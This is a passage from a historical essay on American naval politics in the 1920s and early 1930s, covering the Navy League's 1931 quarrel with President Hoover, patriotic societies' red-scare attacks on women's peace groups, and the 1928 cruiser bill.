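Wadle found that the idea for Navy Day came from inside the Navy Department, and that the assistant secretary, Theodore Roosevelt Jr., the late president's son, persuaded the league to "sponsor" it. The documents Wadle cites support this order of events. Rear-Admiral William Pratt sent Roosevelt "Notes on a Naval Day and Naval Clubs" on 15 July 1922, and Captain Luke McNamee, the director of Naval Intelligence, wrote to Gardiner on 28 July. The standard history, Rappaport's *The Navy League of the United States* (1962), appeared decades before Wadle's research. *Flight Ops in Washington,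 D.C.*, Winkler's centenary article in the league's own magazine, credits Wadle with exposing the part Naval Intelligence played behind the scenes.

The league's sponsorship of Navy Day let the navy celebrate itself without appearing to. The event probably did not begin as a campaign against the treaties, since Pratt, who helped plan it, supported the Washington Treaty. The first celebration was partly an open house, and thousands of people in Norfolk came to see the navy's first aircraft carrier, the Langley. But by 1931 the league was using the day to argue about ratios and tonnage.

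### From Washington to London

The league accepted the Washington Treaty by treating its limits as a building target, much as the British league did with the London Treaty after 1930. Gardiner wrote as if the treaty's battleship ratio applied to the entire American and Japanese fleets. By that reasoning, every time the United States failed to build a cruiser, it fell short of the strength the treaty entitled it to.

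His quarrel with Hoover began before the London conference, when he accused the president of "starving" the navy and of "congenital pacifism". Early in 1930 the league argued in a pamphlet that the United States needed a navy as large as Britain's because it depended just as much on the sea. The league compared the two countries' seaborne trade, which was about equal, and warned that a blockade would cut off American imports of rubber, tin and manganese, a metal used in making steel.

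*Naval Parity* (1930), an editorial in New Zealand's *Otago Daily Times*, argued that this was hard to take seriously, because a complete blockade would starve Britain within months, while the United States could feed itself almost indefinitely. The editorial was right about food. The league did have a point about rubber, as Americans discovered when Japan captured Malaya in 1942, but the danger to a few materials did not make the two countries equally vulnerable, and it was as much an argument for stockpiles as for cruisers.

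Gardiner's main complaint about the London Treaty was that the Americans had accepted six-inch guns for part of their cruiser fleet, which Coolidge had refused to do at Geneva. Gardiner called the concession a "surrender to the British".

The treaty's opponents in the Senate also suspected that Hoover had made private promises to the British. The Senate asked for the negotiating papers, and on 11 July 1930 Hoover replied that there were no secret understandings. He said any senator could read the papers in confidence. The league and the officers who disliked the treaty persuaded very few senators, and on 21 July the Senate approved it by 58 votes to 9, far above the two-thirds it needed.

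After this defeat the league again treated the treaty limits as a target to build up to. It proposed a $767 million building program and demanded that the government quickly build the cruisers the treaty allowed.

### The quarrel of 1931

The Depression made such a program very unlikely. On 6 June 1931 Hoover met naval officials at his camp on the Rapidan River in Virginia to look for savings. According to the *White House Statement on the Economy Conference* (1931), the navy had saved $10 million in the past year and expected to save another $10 million to $15 million in the next. Hoover and the officials also decided to cut activities on Guam to the minimum needed for civil government, because the navy reported that the island no longer had military value.

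The navy's next request did not reflect these savings. It asked for $401 million for the fiscal year beginning in July 1932, up from $360 million for the current year. Hoover wanted about $340 million. Hoover (1931) told reporters in *The President's News Conference* of 29 September that he regretted that the Navy Department had taken its case to the press. He said that if it wanted a public fight, he would ask the American people whether government departments had the right to dictate what the country spent. When a reporter asked, Hoover denied that he had fallen out with the Secretary of the Navy, Charles Adams.

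Hoover cut the budget requests of all departments, not just the navy's. By early November the cuts totaled at least $350 million, of which about a sixth came from the navy.

Gardiner was also alarmed by a proposal from Dino Grandi, the Italian foreign minister, that every country suspend naval building for one year. Its supporters hoped that a pause would improve the atmosphere for the World Disarmament Conference, due to open in February 1932. By the end of October, thirty-six nations, including the United States, Japan and France, had informally agreed to it.

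Meanwhile the league prepared sample speeches on ratios, parity and building plans for admirals to give on Navy Day, and the Navy Department agreed to distribute them. One reached the White House by chance, and Hoover was furious. He already suspected that naval officers were secretly encouraging the league's attacks on his policy. He ordered Adams to withdraw the speeches and tell officers to keep to uncontroversial subjects.

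Hoover's *Statement on Navy Day* (1931) called the navy a force for defence. He wrote that it should be just strong enough to prevent invasion, because a weaker navy would endanger the country and a stronger one would waste money and threaten its neighbours. He warned against both the "extremists" who undermined support for necessary forces and those who wanted to waste public funds on military forces.

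On 28 October, the day after Navy Day, Gardiner published a fourteen-page pamphlet, The President and the Navy. The league advertised on the inside cover that it had specialized in accurate naval information for a quarter of a century. Gardiner accused Hoover of trying "at every turn to restrict, to reduce and to starve" the navy. He suggested that Hoover had not bothered to analyse the effects of the building holiday, and that his earlier proposal to protect food ships in wartime showed "abysmal ignorance" of what navies were for.

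Hoover saw the pamphlet's contents in his morning newspaper and waited nine hours to reply. In *Statement Announcing a Committee of Inquiry Into Misstatements*, Hoover (1931) promised to appoint a committee that would include league members. Government agencies would demonstrate Gardiner's "untruths and distortions of fact" to the committee, and Hoover expected a public correction and an apology when it finished. He also described the pamphlet as part of an "indirect campaign of misinformation" against his efforts to cut spending and avoid higher taxes.

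The league's executive secretary would not give the White House a membership list without approval from the league's officials. Gardiner said he stood by his statement and would welcome an impartial investigation, but that investigating the administration was a job for Congress.

On 2 November Hoover named five men:

- John Hays Hammond, who became chairman, and Eliot Wadsworth, a former assistant secretary of the Treasury, were both league members.
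- Ernest Lee Jahncke was a league member too, but he was also Hoover's Assistant Secretary of the Navy.
- William Castle was Under Secretary of State.
- Hugh Rodman was a retired admiral.

Time reported that the league's executive committee then voted 7 to 1 to support Gardiner. Breckinridge, a Democrat, cast the only vote against. He objected to Gardiner's "unseemly and unjustified language" about the president. After the vote, the league's committee went to lunch at the Metropolitan Club, where Hoover's committee was holding its first meeting in a private room.

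Hoover's committee spent most of two days going through State and Navy Department records and called no witnesses. Its report of about 10,000 words, released on 7 November, found "many inaccuracies, false assertions and erroneous conclusions" in the pamphlet. Gardiner did not apologize. A week later, The Spectator's *Mr. Hoover's Critics* (1931) said the committee had refuted his charges "in every detail".

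### Were the charges true?

The Spectator was too generous to the committee. The Hoover Presidential Library holds the report and reproduces the committee's covering letter in Hoover's public papers. The letter and Time's summary of the report give these answers to Gardiner's main points:

| Gardiner's charge | The committee's answer |
|---|---|
| The Washington Treaty set a 10:6 ratio between the whole American and Japanese fleets. | The ratio covered only capital ships and aircraft carriers. |
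| The London Treaty ratios already applied. | They would apply from 31 December 1936. |
| In 1929 Hoover held up five cruisers, and other countries made no comparable gesture. | He delayed three. Britain suspended two cruisers and cancelled two submarines and a submarine tender. |
| Hoover and Ramsay MacDonald had "admittedly" made agreements that they never fully disclosed. | There were no secret agreements. |
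| Hoover would not let the Senate Foreign Relations Committee see the full record of the London negotiations, even in private. | Any senator could see it if he kept it confidential. |
| American delegates at London surrendered to Britain on cruiser guns. | Naval opinion on the best gun was "far from unanimous". |
| The building holiday would stop work on 87,600 tons of American ships, including seven cruisers. | It would not affect ships already under construction or contract. |
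| Budget cuts threatened naval construction. | Work would continue on sixteen ships. Only six destroyers had been postponed. |
| Protecting food ships in wartime would make wars longer and bloodier. | This was an opinion, outside the scope of the inquiry. |

Gardiner was wrong about the Washington ratio, which anyone could check in the treaty, and about the number of delayed cruisers. Senator Swanson also spoke of three when he protested against the delay in 1929, in a statement reported in Papers Past's *Contrary to Law*. He thought Hoover had no legal right to suspend them. The committee replied that the cruiser act allowed a ship to be started a year late and that the navy had laid down all three within that time.

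Gardiner's worst mistake was to claim that the building holiday would give Britain and Japan an average gain of 17.5 per cent over the United States in smaller warships. He apparently assumed that American shipyards would have to stop work on ships they had already begun. The committee found the same assumption throughout the league's statements and tables. Its most damaging finding was probably that Gardiner had printed some tables he knew were out of date without saying so, since the league advertised its accuracy.

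Some of the committee's other answers were weaker. It was correct about when the London ratios took effect, but Gardiner's underlying complaint was that the United States was not building fast enough to reach them. The committee answered that the country had more treaty tonnage under construction than any other, but a navy that starts well behind can build faster than its rivals and still be behind in 1936.

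The committee had the better case on whether other countries had matched Hoover's gesture in 1929. The United States only delayed the three cruisers, while Britain cancelled some vessels outright. But the committee went too far in claiming that this "proves" the British action was commensurate, because the two countries' cuts involved different kinds of ship.

It could not settle the charge of secret agreements because its main evidence was denials by Hoover and his Secretary of State, Henry Stimson, the men Gardiner was accusing. Gardiner was wrong to write that they had "admittedly" made such agreements, since Hoover had denied it to the Senate "with the utmost emphasis" in July 1930. It was up to Gardiner to show that the denial was false.

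Gardiner exaggerated when he charged that Hoover had refused to show the papers to senators, but the committee also exaggerated when it called his statement "without foundation". Hoover had not refused, and two members of the Foreign Relations Committee had been delegates at London. But he had attached a condition that kept senators from using what they read in public debate.

The disputes over guns and food ships were matters of judgment. Pratt, by then Chief of Naval Operations, supported the London Treaty despite the navy's usual preference for eight-inch guns. Gardiner argued that blockades shorten wars by starving the enemy. "Abysmal ignorance" was a poor description of Hoover, who had organized food relief in Europe during and after the First World War and understood the effects of blockade as well as almost anyone.

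The most important question was whether Hoover meant to build the fleet that the treaties allowed. He had told the committee to examine only facts, not Gardiner's opinions or the navy's budget and general policies. Even so, the committee called Gardiner's assumption about the president's attitude to the navy "wholly unwarranted".

That went too far. Senator Frederick Hale, chairman of the Naval Affairs Committee, sponsored a bill to authorize a full treaty fleet, and *Time* reported that Hoover had been reluctant to adopt such a policy because it could cost close to $1 billion. Hoover later wrote in his *Statement on Navy Day* that the United States would have to build to full London strength if disarmament talks finally failed, but he clearly hoped to avoid this. He could still keep the ratios if other countries agreed to reduce their fleets, so the committee was right that he had not abandoned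 the ratios. But Gardiner correctly saw that Hoover did not want to reach them by building.

The way Hoover set up the inquiry also made it poorly suited to judge his own conduct. Two of its five members worked for him, and Castle had been ambassador in Tokyo during the London negotiations. Hoover had also announced the result in advance, saying in his *Statement on the Committee of Inquiry Into Misstatements* (1931), while he was still waiting for the league's membership list, that the committee would "establish the untruths" in the pamphlet. The committee could reliably correct Gardiner on treaty texts, dates and numbers of ships, because other people could check its work. But its verdict on secret promises or the president's intentions carried little more weight than Hoover's own word.

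Like Gardiner, the World Peace Foundation of Boston got into trouble over statistics that week. It had used figures from a League of Nations journal to claim that the United States was spending $553 million on its navy and Britain only $243 million. Adams published a long rebuttal. He put American spending at $375 million and British Empire spending at $350 million, not counting British naval aviation, and accused the foundation of presenting figures in a way "insidiously inimical to the United States". The next day he condemned the Navy League's methods as well. The foundation's total for American spending was almost 50 percent higher than Adams's, so campaigners on either side could choose a figure that suited them.

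### What the quarrel changed

The pamphlet had no visible effect on the navy's budget. On 12 November Hoover fixed it at $343 million, very close to the figure he had wanted in September. Time's *Army & Navy* described him finishing the budget with the league "growling behind him". Spending on new ships would rise from $53 million to $57 million, but in September Hoover had been willing to consider up to $65 million. He said the navy would lose no men and decommission no fighting ships. He also kept all the navy yards open to protect jobs, although naval officials believed some of the yards' products could be made more cheaply elsewhere.

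The quarrel did not break the league either. Its leaders were mostly Republicans, yet all but one of those who voted had supported Gardiner against a Republican president. It is less clear whether ordinary members and donors agreed. Time magazine suggested that Gardiner welcomed the inquiry because it would publicize his cause.

Answering Gardiner also brought Hoover some unwanted publicity abroad. The Spectator pointed out that he had been forced to advertise, three months before the World Disarmament Conference, that the United States was building more treaty tonnage than any other country.

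## How did American patriotic societies attack the peace movement?

The Navy League of the United States argued mainly about ships. Its allies in the patriotic societies also wanted a bigger navy, but they spent much of their energy attacking the people who campaigned for a smaller one, often accusing them of serving Moscow.

The American Legion was the main organization for US veterans of the First World War, and the American Legion Auxiliary was its women's branch. The Daughters of the American Revolution (DAR) admitted women descended from supporters of the Revolution. LoCasto and Sklar (1998), in *Pacifism vs. Patriotism in Women's Organizations in the 1920s*, explain that the DAR limited itself to monuments and patriotic celebrations until the war, when its relief work and war bonds brought it public recognition that its leaders enjoyed. Two smaller groups, the National Security League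 and the American Defense Society, survived from the wartime campaign for preparedness, meaning strong armed forces in peacetime.

### What the societies wanted

The societies wanted the government to carry out the National Defense Act of 1920, which originally provided for a peacetime army of 280,000 men and a National Guard of 454,000. The actual forces were much smaller. The societies also wanted more cruisers, stricter immigration and deportation laws, and no diplomatic recognition of Soviet Russia.

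Still, the DAR did not oppose naval treaties altogether. In 1921 it lent the government its Memorial Continental Hall for the Washington conference. In *A Message From the President General*, its president, Minor (1921), assured members that the conference aimed only to limit armaments "to a minimum consistent with national defense", and she rejected pacifism because the world "cannot yet dispense with the police". In April 1928, when peace groups were fighting a large cruiser program, the DAR's annual congress asked for a navy "fulfilling the 5-5-3 ratio" agreed at Washington, as the press report *D. A. R. Disciplines Insurgent Member* (1928) records. Like Gardiner of the Navy League, the DAR treated the battleship ratio as a building target for the whole fleet.

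The Legion supported parity with Britain, which proved useful to President Hoover. In July 1929, as he and the British were preparing to negotiate, the Legion's national commander, Paul McNutt, wrote to assure him of its support. Hoover (1929) welcomed this in a published reply, *Letter to the National Commander of the American Legion on Naval Parity*, and argued that it was better to try for parity by agreement, since rival building programs had produced "only disparity, not parity". He also told McNutt that the problems were far more difficult than the "simple formula" the commander had suggested. The word "parity" was convenient for both men because it could appeal to Legion members who wanted more American cruisers as well as to Hoover, who hoped to need fewer.

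### From votes for women to disarmament

The accusation that peace groups were working for communism came partly from the campaign against votes for women. Erickson's *So much for men* (2004) traces it to 1917, when the anti-suffragists had just been defeated in New York and many of their moderate leaders drifted away. Those who remained accused suffragists, pacifists, socialists and feminists of conspiring together. In 1918 they founded a newspaper, the Woman Patriot, to defend the family and the state against "Feminism and Socialism". After women won the vote in 1920, the paper made the same charge against the peace movement. It attacked many of the same people, including Jane Addams of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom and Carrie Chapman Catt, who had led the largest suffrage organization.

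The societies used the Lusk report as a handbook. A New York legislative committee published this four-volume study of radical activities in 1920. The committee alleged that socialists had exploited the pacifist movement to spread their ideas among educated people. Critics soon discredited the report, but LoCasto and Sklar show that the societies kept using it to identify subversives.

The War Department also had reasons to attack the peace movement. Congress was tired of war and refused to give the department the larger army budgets it wanted, and the Women's International League had campaigned against them. *The Spider Web Chart* (Freeman, 1995) dates the department's public attacks to 1922, when Secretary of War John Weeks and several generals began to denounce pacifist groups. One of those generals, Amos Fries, headed the Chemical Warfare Service, which he had recently saved from abolition.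 A witness for the league testified in 1921 and 1922 that the service should be eliminated, according to *How Did the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom Campaign against Chemical Warfare* (Sobek, 2001).

The societies reasoned that because communists wanted the United States disarmed, anyone else who wanted disarmament was either a communist or a dupe. By that logic, President Harding and his Secretary of State were dupes too, since they had called the Washington conference. Their fear of communism was often sincere. Even Catt accepted that communists in the United States were trying to overthrow the government, but she could not find any in the women's clubs.

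### The spider web chart

The most famous piece of evidence was a chart by Lucia Maxwell, a DAR member and the librarian of Fries's Chemical Warfare Service. Erickson dates it to 1922 and Freeman to May 1923. The later date seems more likely, because the women who complained about the chart said it referred to the organizations of 1922–23.

A column down the middle of the chart listed women's organizations. It presented them as members of the Women's Joint Congressional Committee, a clearing house through which seventeen national women's groups followed legislation in Washington, and as partners of Frederick Libby's National Council for Prevention of War (NCPW). The names of prominent women ran along the sides, with notes on their opinions and memberships, and a web of lines joined the women to the organizations. The heading, taken from the Lusk report, described the "Socialist-Pacifist Movement"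 in America as an integral part of international socialism. At the bottom, Maxwell added a poem about "Miss Bolsheviki", who disarms America from inside the women's clubs while her male comrades throw bombs.

Catt (1924), in *The Lie Factory*, uses the work of a New York World reporter to describe how Maxwell collected her material. Maxwell wrote to radical women and pretended to share their views. One of them, a former organizer for the National Woman's Party, replied that she believed in some form of communism, which would need a revolution, "peaceful if possible, bloody if necessary". The National Woman's Party belonged neither to the women's committee nor to the NCPW. Fries nevertheless quoted the letter in a December 1922 speech in Kansas City as evidence that the NCPW wanted to establish communism in America.

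The chart reached a large audience in March 1924, when Henry Ford's newspaper, the Dearborn Independent, printed it with an article on whether Bolshevists were using women's clubs. The women's committee traced the chart to the War Department and delivered a letter of protest to Weeks on 2 April. Catt (1924) printed the correspondence in *Poison Propaganda*. The committee pointed out that the Women's International League had never been one of its members, although the chart used the League to connect the committee to many of the women named. Only seven of the committee's seventeen organizations belonged to the NCPW. In its letter, the committee warned that twelve million women voters would not tolerate the attack. Freeman adds that Maxwell had mistakenly included her own society, the DAR, in the chart.

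Weeks replied two weeks later that he had ordered the service to destroy its copies. He had also told Fries to inform everyone who had received a chart from his office that it contained errors, and to ask them to destroy it. The committee's chairman, Maud Wood Park, thanked him but asked that Fries specify the errors, since a vague correction would not change anyone's mind. Catt criticized the settlement because the committee had cleared only itself and left the other women on the chart "out in the cold".

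Weeks could not recall copies already in private hands. An association of Kentucky industries reprinted the newspaper articles as a leaflet. In 1926 opponents of the Sheppard–Towner Act, which funded care for mothers and infants, had the chart read into the Congressional Record. Senators could not be sued for putting it there. Catt (1927), in *Lies-At-Large*, complained that the material filled sixty-nine columns and was then mailed free to thousands of people.

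Libby had less success with the War Department than the women's committee had. In March 1924 General Albert Bowley told the Chamber of Commerce in Columbus, Ohio, that Libby was a communist who travelled to Russia for his instructions. Libby had never been to Russia. When people asked Bowley for proof, he referred them to J. E. Eichelberger of the Woman Patriot, the newspaper columnist Fred Marvin, and R. M. Whitney, secretary of the American Defense Society. None of them supplied any. The NCPW took sworn statements about the speech to Weeks in June, and he received its deputation coolly.

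Catt concluded that the generals were "gullible patriots" who repeated what Eichelberger and his friends told them. This was too kind to Fries, whose librarian had gathered the evidence by deception and whose service stood to lose from disarmament. Sklar and Baker (1998) report in *How Did Women Peace Activists Respond to "Red Scare" Attacks* that military intelligence officers also followed members of the Women's International League throughout the 1920s and worked with the Legion to keep records on suspected radicals. Intruders often broke into the league's New York office and stole or disturbed its files.

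### Doubtful speakers

Peace groups depended on lectures, so patriotic societies tried to keep them out of lecture halls. In August 1926 Ida Floyd White, the head of the DAR in Florida, sent club and college presidents a circular about Lucia Ames Mead, a veteran peace campaigner who was about to tour the South for the NCPW. White (1926), in *Ida Floyd White to Hamilton Holt*, called the tour "a serious menace" and urged the recipients to prevent Mead from being heard. She claimed that the program of the Women's International League, of which Mead was a prominent member, included abolishing the army, the navy and private property. The Military Order of the World War, an officers' society, had helped to collect the information.

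One copy went to Hamilton Holt, the president of Rollins College, who had known Mead for twenty years. In *Hamilton Holt to Ida Floyd White* (1926), he replied that he had not heard Mead was coming and would now invite her to speak. He corrected the circular point by point, explaining that Mead wanted the United States to disarm jointly with other countries, not alone, and that she did not approve of the Soviet government. He also offered to send White one of Mead's books. Holt could answer this way because he knew Mead personally. A school principal or Rotary Club secretary who had never heard of her would have found it much easier to decline the lecture.

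In 1927 the Daughters of the American Revolution's *Doubtful Speakers* named nearly ninety women, most with a label of one or two words. Some labels were fair. Jeannette Rankin, the first woman elected to Congress, was a pacifist, and Rose Pastor Stokes was a communist. But the list also labeled Lillian Wald, who had pioneered public health nursing, a communist and the journalist Ida Tarbell a radical. Mary Woolley, the president of Mount Holyoke College, was listed as "Pacifist, Radical". Five years later President Hoover sent her to Geneva as an American delegate to the World Disarmament Conference.

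In the winter of 1926–27, Catt found DAR members in California handing out similar literature. A DAR pamphlet, *The Common Enemy*, apparently listed about 250 societies as dangerous. Catt decided to answer with an open letter and asked Addams for help. In *Jane Addams to Carrie Chapman Catt, May 31, 1927*, Addams (1927) supplied the facts but thought it would be better to be "thrown to the lions". She wrote that a colleague's earlier reply to such charges had perhaps done as much harm as good.

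In July Catt went ahead and released her letter to the Associated Press. She told Addams she hoped liberals inside the DAR would suppress the pamphlets. In *National Defense Work of D.A.R. Upheld*, the DAR's president, Brosseau (1927), answered that national defence included fighting "communistic propaganda". She claimed President Coolidge's approval and treated the criticism as a compliment, reasoning that Catt would not have bothered to attack an organization without influence. So Addams was right that replying would not change the leaders' minds, though Catt's hope that liberal members would act was more realistic.

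### The revolt inside the Daughters

Some members already doubted what their officers told them. Around February 1927, one of them wrote to Jane Addams to ask for her side of the story (Evans, 1927, *Mrs. I.E. Evans to Jane Addams*). A year later Eleanor St. Omer Roy, a DAR member who also worked in the office of the Women's International League, protested to Brosseau in a letter that the Baltimore Sun printed. Then Helen Tufts Bailie of Massachusetts discovered a blacklist meant to guide chapters in her state on which speakers were safe to invite. In April 1928 she accused the DAR of spying on people and blacklisting them on the basis of secret sources. The Jewish Daily Bulletin's *D. A. R. Policy is Assailed, Charged with Espionage by Protest Committee* (1928) reported that several well-known members had joined her Committee of Protest.

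The leaders won easily at that month's congress in Washington. Delegates pledged allegiance to the policies of the National Defense Committee, which the DAR had set up in 1925 to fight radicalism, and voted to keep funding it with at least ten cents per member. They also punished Ellenore Dutcher Key, who had seconded a motion by Roy. Key had designed the society's official pin nearly thirty years earlier and still held the contract to produce it. She tried to retract her remarks, but Brosseau would not let her speak until the resolution against her was before the congress. The delegates then voted unanimously to end her contract. The DAR later expelled Bailie.

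The blacklist still embarrassed the DAR. Time reported that a dozen members in New Haven resigned soon after the congress. One was married to the Yale economist Irving Fisher, who was on the list. Another had married into the Winchester rifle family and was unlikely to oppose armaments. Some of the banned speakers, as the "Sons and Daughters of the Blacklist," planned a comic dinner for Bailie and invited Coolidge, who had once endorsed one of the listed societies. Addams said she already had more speaking engagements than she could fill.

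These resignations did not change the DAR's policy, and they damaged the organization less than an internal revolt had damaged the British Navy League six years earlier, because the DAR's leaders kept their majority and their income.

### A patriotic answer to the peace conferences

In January 1925 nine national women's organizations met in Washington for Catt's first Conference on the Cause and Cure of War. According to the *Aims of the Conference* (1925), every delegate was supposed to pass on what she learned to her organization's local branches. A month later Claire Oliphant, president of the American Legion Auxiliary and a former anti-suffragist, brought delegates from sixteen women's patriotic societies to Washington for the first Women's Patriotic Conference on National Defense. Oliphant probably borrowed the format from Catt's conference, since the two were almost identical and her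 delegates also took lessons home. She said that most American women rejected the peace movement's program and deserved a national hearing of their own.

The conference met every year until at least the 1950s and grew to between twenty-five and forty societies. The delegates posed with the president at the White House, visited the war graves at Arlington and listened to long speeches by officers and congressmen. They learned that the navy had fallen behind in cruisers and that the London Treaty of 1930 still allowed the United States to build another 73,000 tons of them. Other speakers, Marvin among them, warned of radicals in schools, churches and government. At the end the delegates passed resolutions, which often reached newspapers and politicians.

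Some observers at the time thought men were using these women. One reported that military officers wanted to confront the Women's International League but felt they could not "attack a group of women", so they looked for other women to do it. Erickson thinks the two sides used each other. The officers and professional anti-radicals gained an audience and respectable allies, while the women gained information, publicity and access to government, and made their own decisions once the speakers had left. Her account is more convincing, because many of these women had been fighting radicalism since the suffrage campaign. The women also presented national defence as women's work, an extension of guarding the home, which gave former opponents of women's suffrage a reason to vote and lobby.

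### How much damage did the attacks do?

The peace groups spent a great deal of time answering the attacks. The Women's International League adopted a policy of writing to its accusers and refuting each claim, and Catt wrote a series of articles. After a general made six accusations in one speech, Libby's supporters needed sworn statements, a written rebuttal and a visit to the Secretary of War to answer them.

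The accusations also strained coalitions. On 20 January 1925, during Catt's conference, the Evening Star's *Peace Groups Strife Renewed in Two Centers in Capitol* (1925) reported "disintegration and bitter strife" among other peace bodies. According to its headline, the "Women's League" had quit the "National Council", apparently meaning that the Women's International League had left the National Council of Women. The league's departure meant that patriotic societies could no longer attack the council for that association, but it also left the league more isolated.

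Local groups were more vulnerable than famous speakers. Addams could dismiss a blacklist because other audiences wanted to hear her. In April 1926, an organizer for the Women's International League came to Sioux City, Iowa, to start a branch and found a small group of educated, older women willing to help. The local Legion, led by young veterans, defeated them easily.

Historians disagree about the effect of these attacks. Delegard, in *Battling Miss Bolsheviki* (2012), argues that conservative women pushed once-respected reformers out of respectable politics and forced most women's clubs to stop campaigning for social welfare. Sklar and Baker concede that the peace movement could not stop the accusations, but they emphasize that the Women's International League survived and achieved a great deal. Erickson focuses more on what the conservative women built for themselves than on what they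 destroyed, though she considers their conference one of their most effective weapons against the peace movement.

An organization can survive attacks and still lose members, allies and meetings, so survival alone does not show that the societies did little harm. Delegard's case for serious damage is strongest on welfare. Congress let the Sheppard–Towner program expire in 1929, but the charge of communism was not the only cause, because doctors had also fought the program. The damage to the campaign for naval limits is harder to see. The societies made it more difficult to speak for disarmament in many towns, but the cause remained respectable in Washington, where the Senate easily approved the London Treaty in 1930.

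## Who won the fight over the American cruiser bill of 1928 and 1929?

The two American camps clashed most directly in Congress, where they fought over new warships from December 1927 to February 1929. After the Geneva conference failed, the General Board drew up the largest building program since 1916, which Fanning puts at 71 ships for $725 million. President Coolidge supported the program. Peace groups set out to defeat it, and within three months it had shrunk to sixteen ships.

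| | Navy's request, December 1927 | House committee's bill, February 1928 |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 25 | 15 |
| Aircraft carriers | 5 | 1 |
| Destroyers and flotilla leaders | 9 | 0 |
| Submarines | 32 | 0 |
| Total ships | 71 | 16 |
| Cost | $725 million | $274 million |

Fanning gives the cost of the smaller bill as $224 million, but this is probably a mistake. The Spectator (1928) reported a limit of $17 million a ship, which comes to $255 million for the cruisers alone. The Auckland Star (1928) put the whole program at £54.8 million. At five dollars to the pound, that is $274 million, which leaves $19 million for the carrier.

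### How 71 ships became 16

The first opposition to the navy's request came from its supporters in Congress. Secretary of the Navy Curtis Wilbur wanted no fixed date for finishing the ships and wanted the president to be free to suspend the work whenever he thought it advisable. The House Naval Affairs Committee rejected this plan in January 1928. Time reported that the committee voted 15 to 1 to rewrite the program, a vote that one Democratic congressman called a slap in the face for Coolidge. Republicans on the committee wanted "actual iron and steel" ships instead of a "paper fleet", according to the press report *United States Navy*.

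They had reason to be suspicious. Congress had authorized eight cruisers in 1924, but two years later the navy had begun work towards only five. Time reported that Coolidge wanted to postpone the other three to bring the naval powers to a new disarmament agreement. When committee members demanded money for the three, he offered to authorize ten more later. He then told reporters that the ten were merely a program and that he would approve nothing for present construction.

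Peace groups objected to the ships themselves. The Federal Council of Churches asked each of its city federations to send a hundred telegrams from leading citizens. The American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker body, sent large numbers of letters to Congress and the White House. Frederick Libby's NCPW hired two experienced lobbyists and produced a campaign handbook. After about eight weeks of this lobbying, Fred Britten, the Illinois Republican who led the fight for the bill and became the committee's chairman later in 1928, announced that the committee was withdrawing the bill. On 23 February the committee adopted the program of fifteen cruisers and one carrier.

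The timing suggests that the protest worked. In mid-January Britten was still predicting that the navy would get the whole program within five years, at a cost that newspapers put at $740 million. Six weeks later he had given up 55 of the 71 ships. When Loren Black, a New York congressman, asked whether the peace groups had caused the reduction, Britten avoided a direct answer. But although he despised these groups, he came close to admitting their influence when he said that the committee had written the new bill after considerable opposition from a "number of so-called peace societies, pacifists, and communistic societies".

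Cuts by Britain, the main rival, also made a large American program harder to justify. William Bridgeman, the First Lord of the Admiralty, had postponed two cruisers from the 1927 program, and on 21 January he cancelled a heavy cruiser planned for 1928. Fanning thinks he was trying to save money, to answer foreign criticism of Britain's stand at Geneva and possibly to restrain the American bill. The peace groups therefore cannot take all the credit, and Fanning says only that they "probably" helped to force the navy to reconsider.

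### Britten and the peace witnesses

The committee's hearings let the big-navy side attack its opponents in public. William Hull, a Quaker professor at Swarthmore College in Pennsylvania, testified against the bill for a delegation that claimed to speak for Protestants, Catholics and Jews. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Said to Speak in Behalf of Protestants, Catholics and Jews* reports that the rabbi and the Catholic priest who were due to appear with him were delayed and missed the session.

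Besides answering Hull's evidence, Britten asked a friendly witness, an official of the DAR, to recommend that her society pass a resolution asking Swarthmore to dismiss Hull. She agreed, and said that if any other country wanted Dr. Hull, "[we] would gladly give him to them". Patriotic societies were already circulating blacklists of peace speakers, but Britten was a congressman using an official hearing to suggest that a witness should lose his job for testifying.

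The head of the American Legion called Libby and his fellow pacifists "white-livered yellow people" and questioned their right to live in a democracy. On the floor of the House, Britten called Libby "communistic" and blamed him for hundreds of letters from misguided people. When Laura Puffer Morgan, the NCPW's disarmament lobbyist, complained about how Britten had run the hearings, he replied that it had been hard to keep order with so many women "clamoring for attention". He called the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom a "real menace" to the government.

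The big-navy side also had to defend its conduct. When Wilbur appeared on the House floor during the 15 March debate, Congressman Huddleston protested that his presence was illegal and an attempt to influence Congress. According to the press report *U.S. Navy*, the quarrel kept the chamber in uproar for some time.

The insults seem to have achieved little. The committee still cut the program by more than three-quarters, and the peace groups kept campaigning for another year. The House passed the smaller bill by 287 votes to 58 on 17 March. Peace society members had filled the visitors' gallery, and according to *The American Navy*, a newspaper account of the vote, they rose and left.

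### The campaign during the Senate's delay

The Senate's naval committee reported the bill on 3 May, but on 26 May the full Senate voted 44 to 22 against it. The Evening Post's *American Navy* (1928) described the vote as a defeat, and noted that Congress was about to adjourn with much business unfinished. The Senate was probably refusing to take up the bill before the adjournment, since it returned to the same bill the following winter.

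The delay gave Gardiner, the American Navy League's president, more than eight months to lobby senators. He wrote most of the league's publicity himself and monitored the peace groups. Fanning repeats a claim that he "practically wore a groove between Capitol Hill and Navy League headquarters" carrying the navy's figures.

The league's main argument compared American trade with British trade, and it used this argument again in 1930. It added that the United States, like Britain, imported more food than it exported, though this did not make Americans as vulnerable to a blockade as the British.

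A fuller version of the argument appeared in July 1928 in the journal of the U.S. Naval Institute, a professional society for naval officers. The article described the United States as virtually an island, dependent on the sea for its relations with every country except Canada and Mexico. It defined sea power as a merchant fleet and a navy to protect it. It argued that a country letting its commercial rivals carry its goods was like a department store letting a competitor handle its deliveries. Before the war, European shipping lines had given American exporters poor service to South America. Since then, the government's Shipping Board had run its own lines there, and American trade had grown rapidly.

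The South American example was a good argument for merchant ships, but it did not show that the country needed fifteen cruisers. Fiorello LaGuardia, a New York congressman, had cited the same concern in opposing the bill in March, saying that the money should go to the merchant marine.

The article was more persuasive about neutrality. In a war between other countries, it argued, both sides would interfere with American trade as far as they dared, and how far they dared would depend on the size of the American navy. For example, it said, the United States had felt free to seize Dutch merchant ships in the First World War, though it paid for them, because nobody expected the Dutch to fight unless they were invaded. It also suggested that a stronger American navy might have deterred Germany from the submarine campaign that brought the United States into the war. Readers could accept the neutrality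 argument without believing that Britain would attack America, since Britain only had to fight another country and impose another blockade.

Neutral trade also mattered to senators who distrusted foreign commitments. Senator Borah and several others added an amendment to the cruiser bill that reaffirmed the right of neutral ships to sail without search or seizure.

### Why Britain and not Japan?

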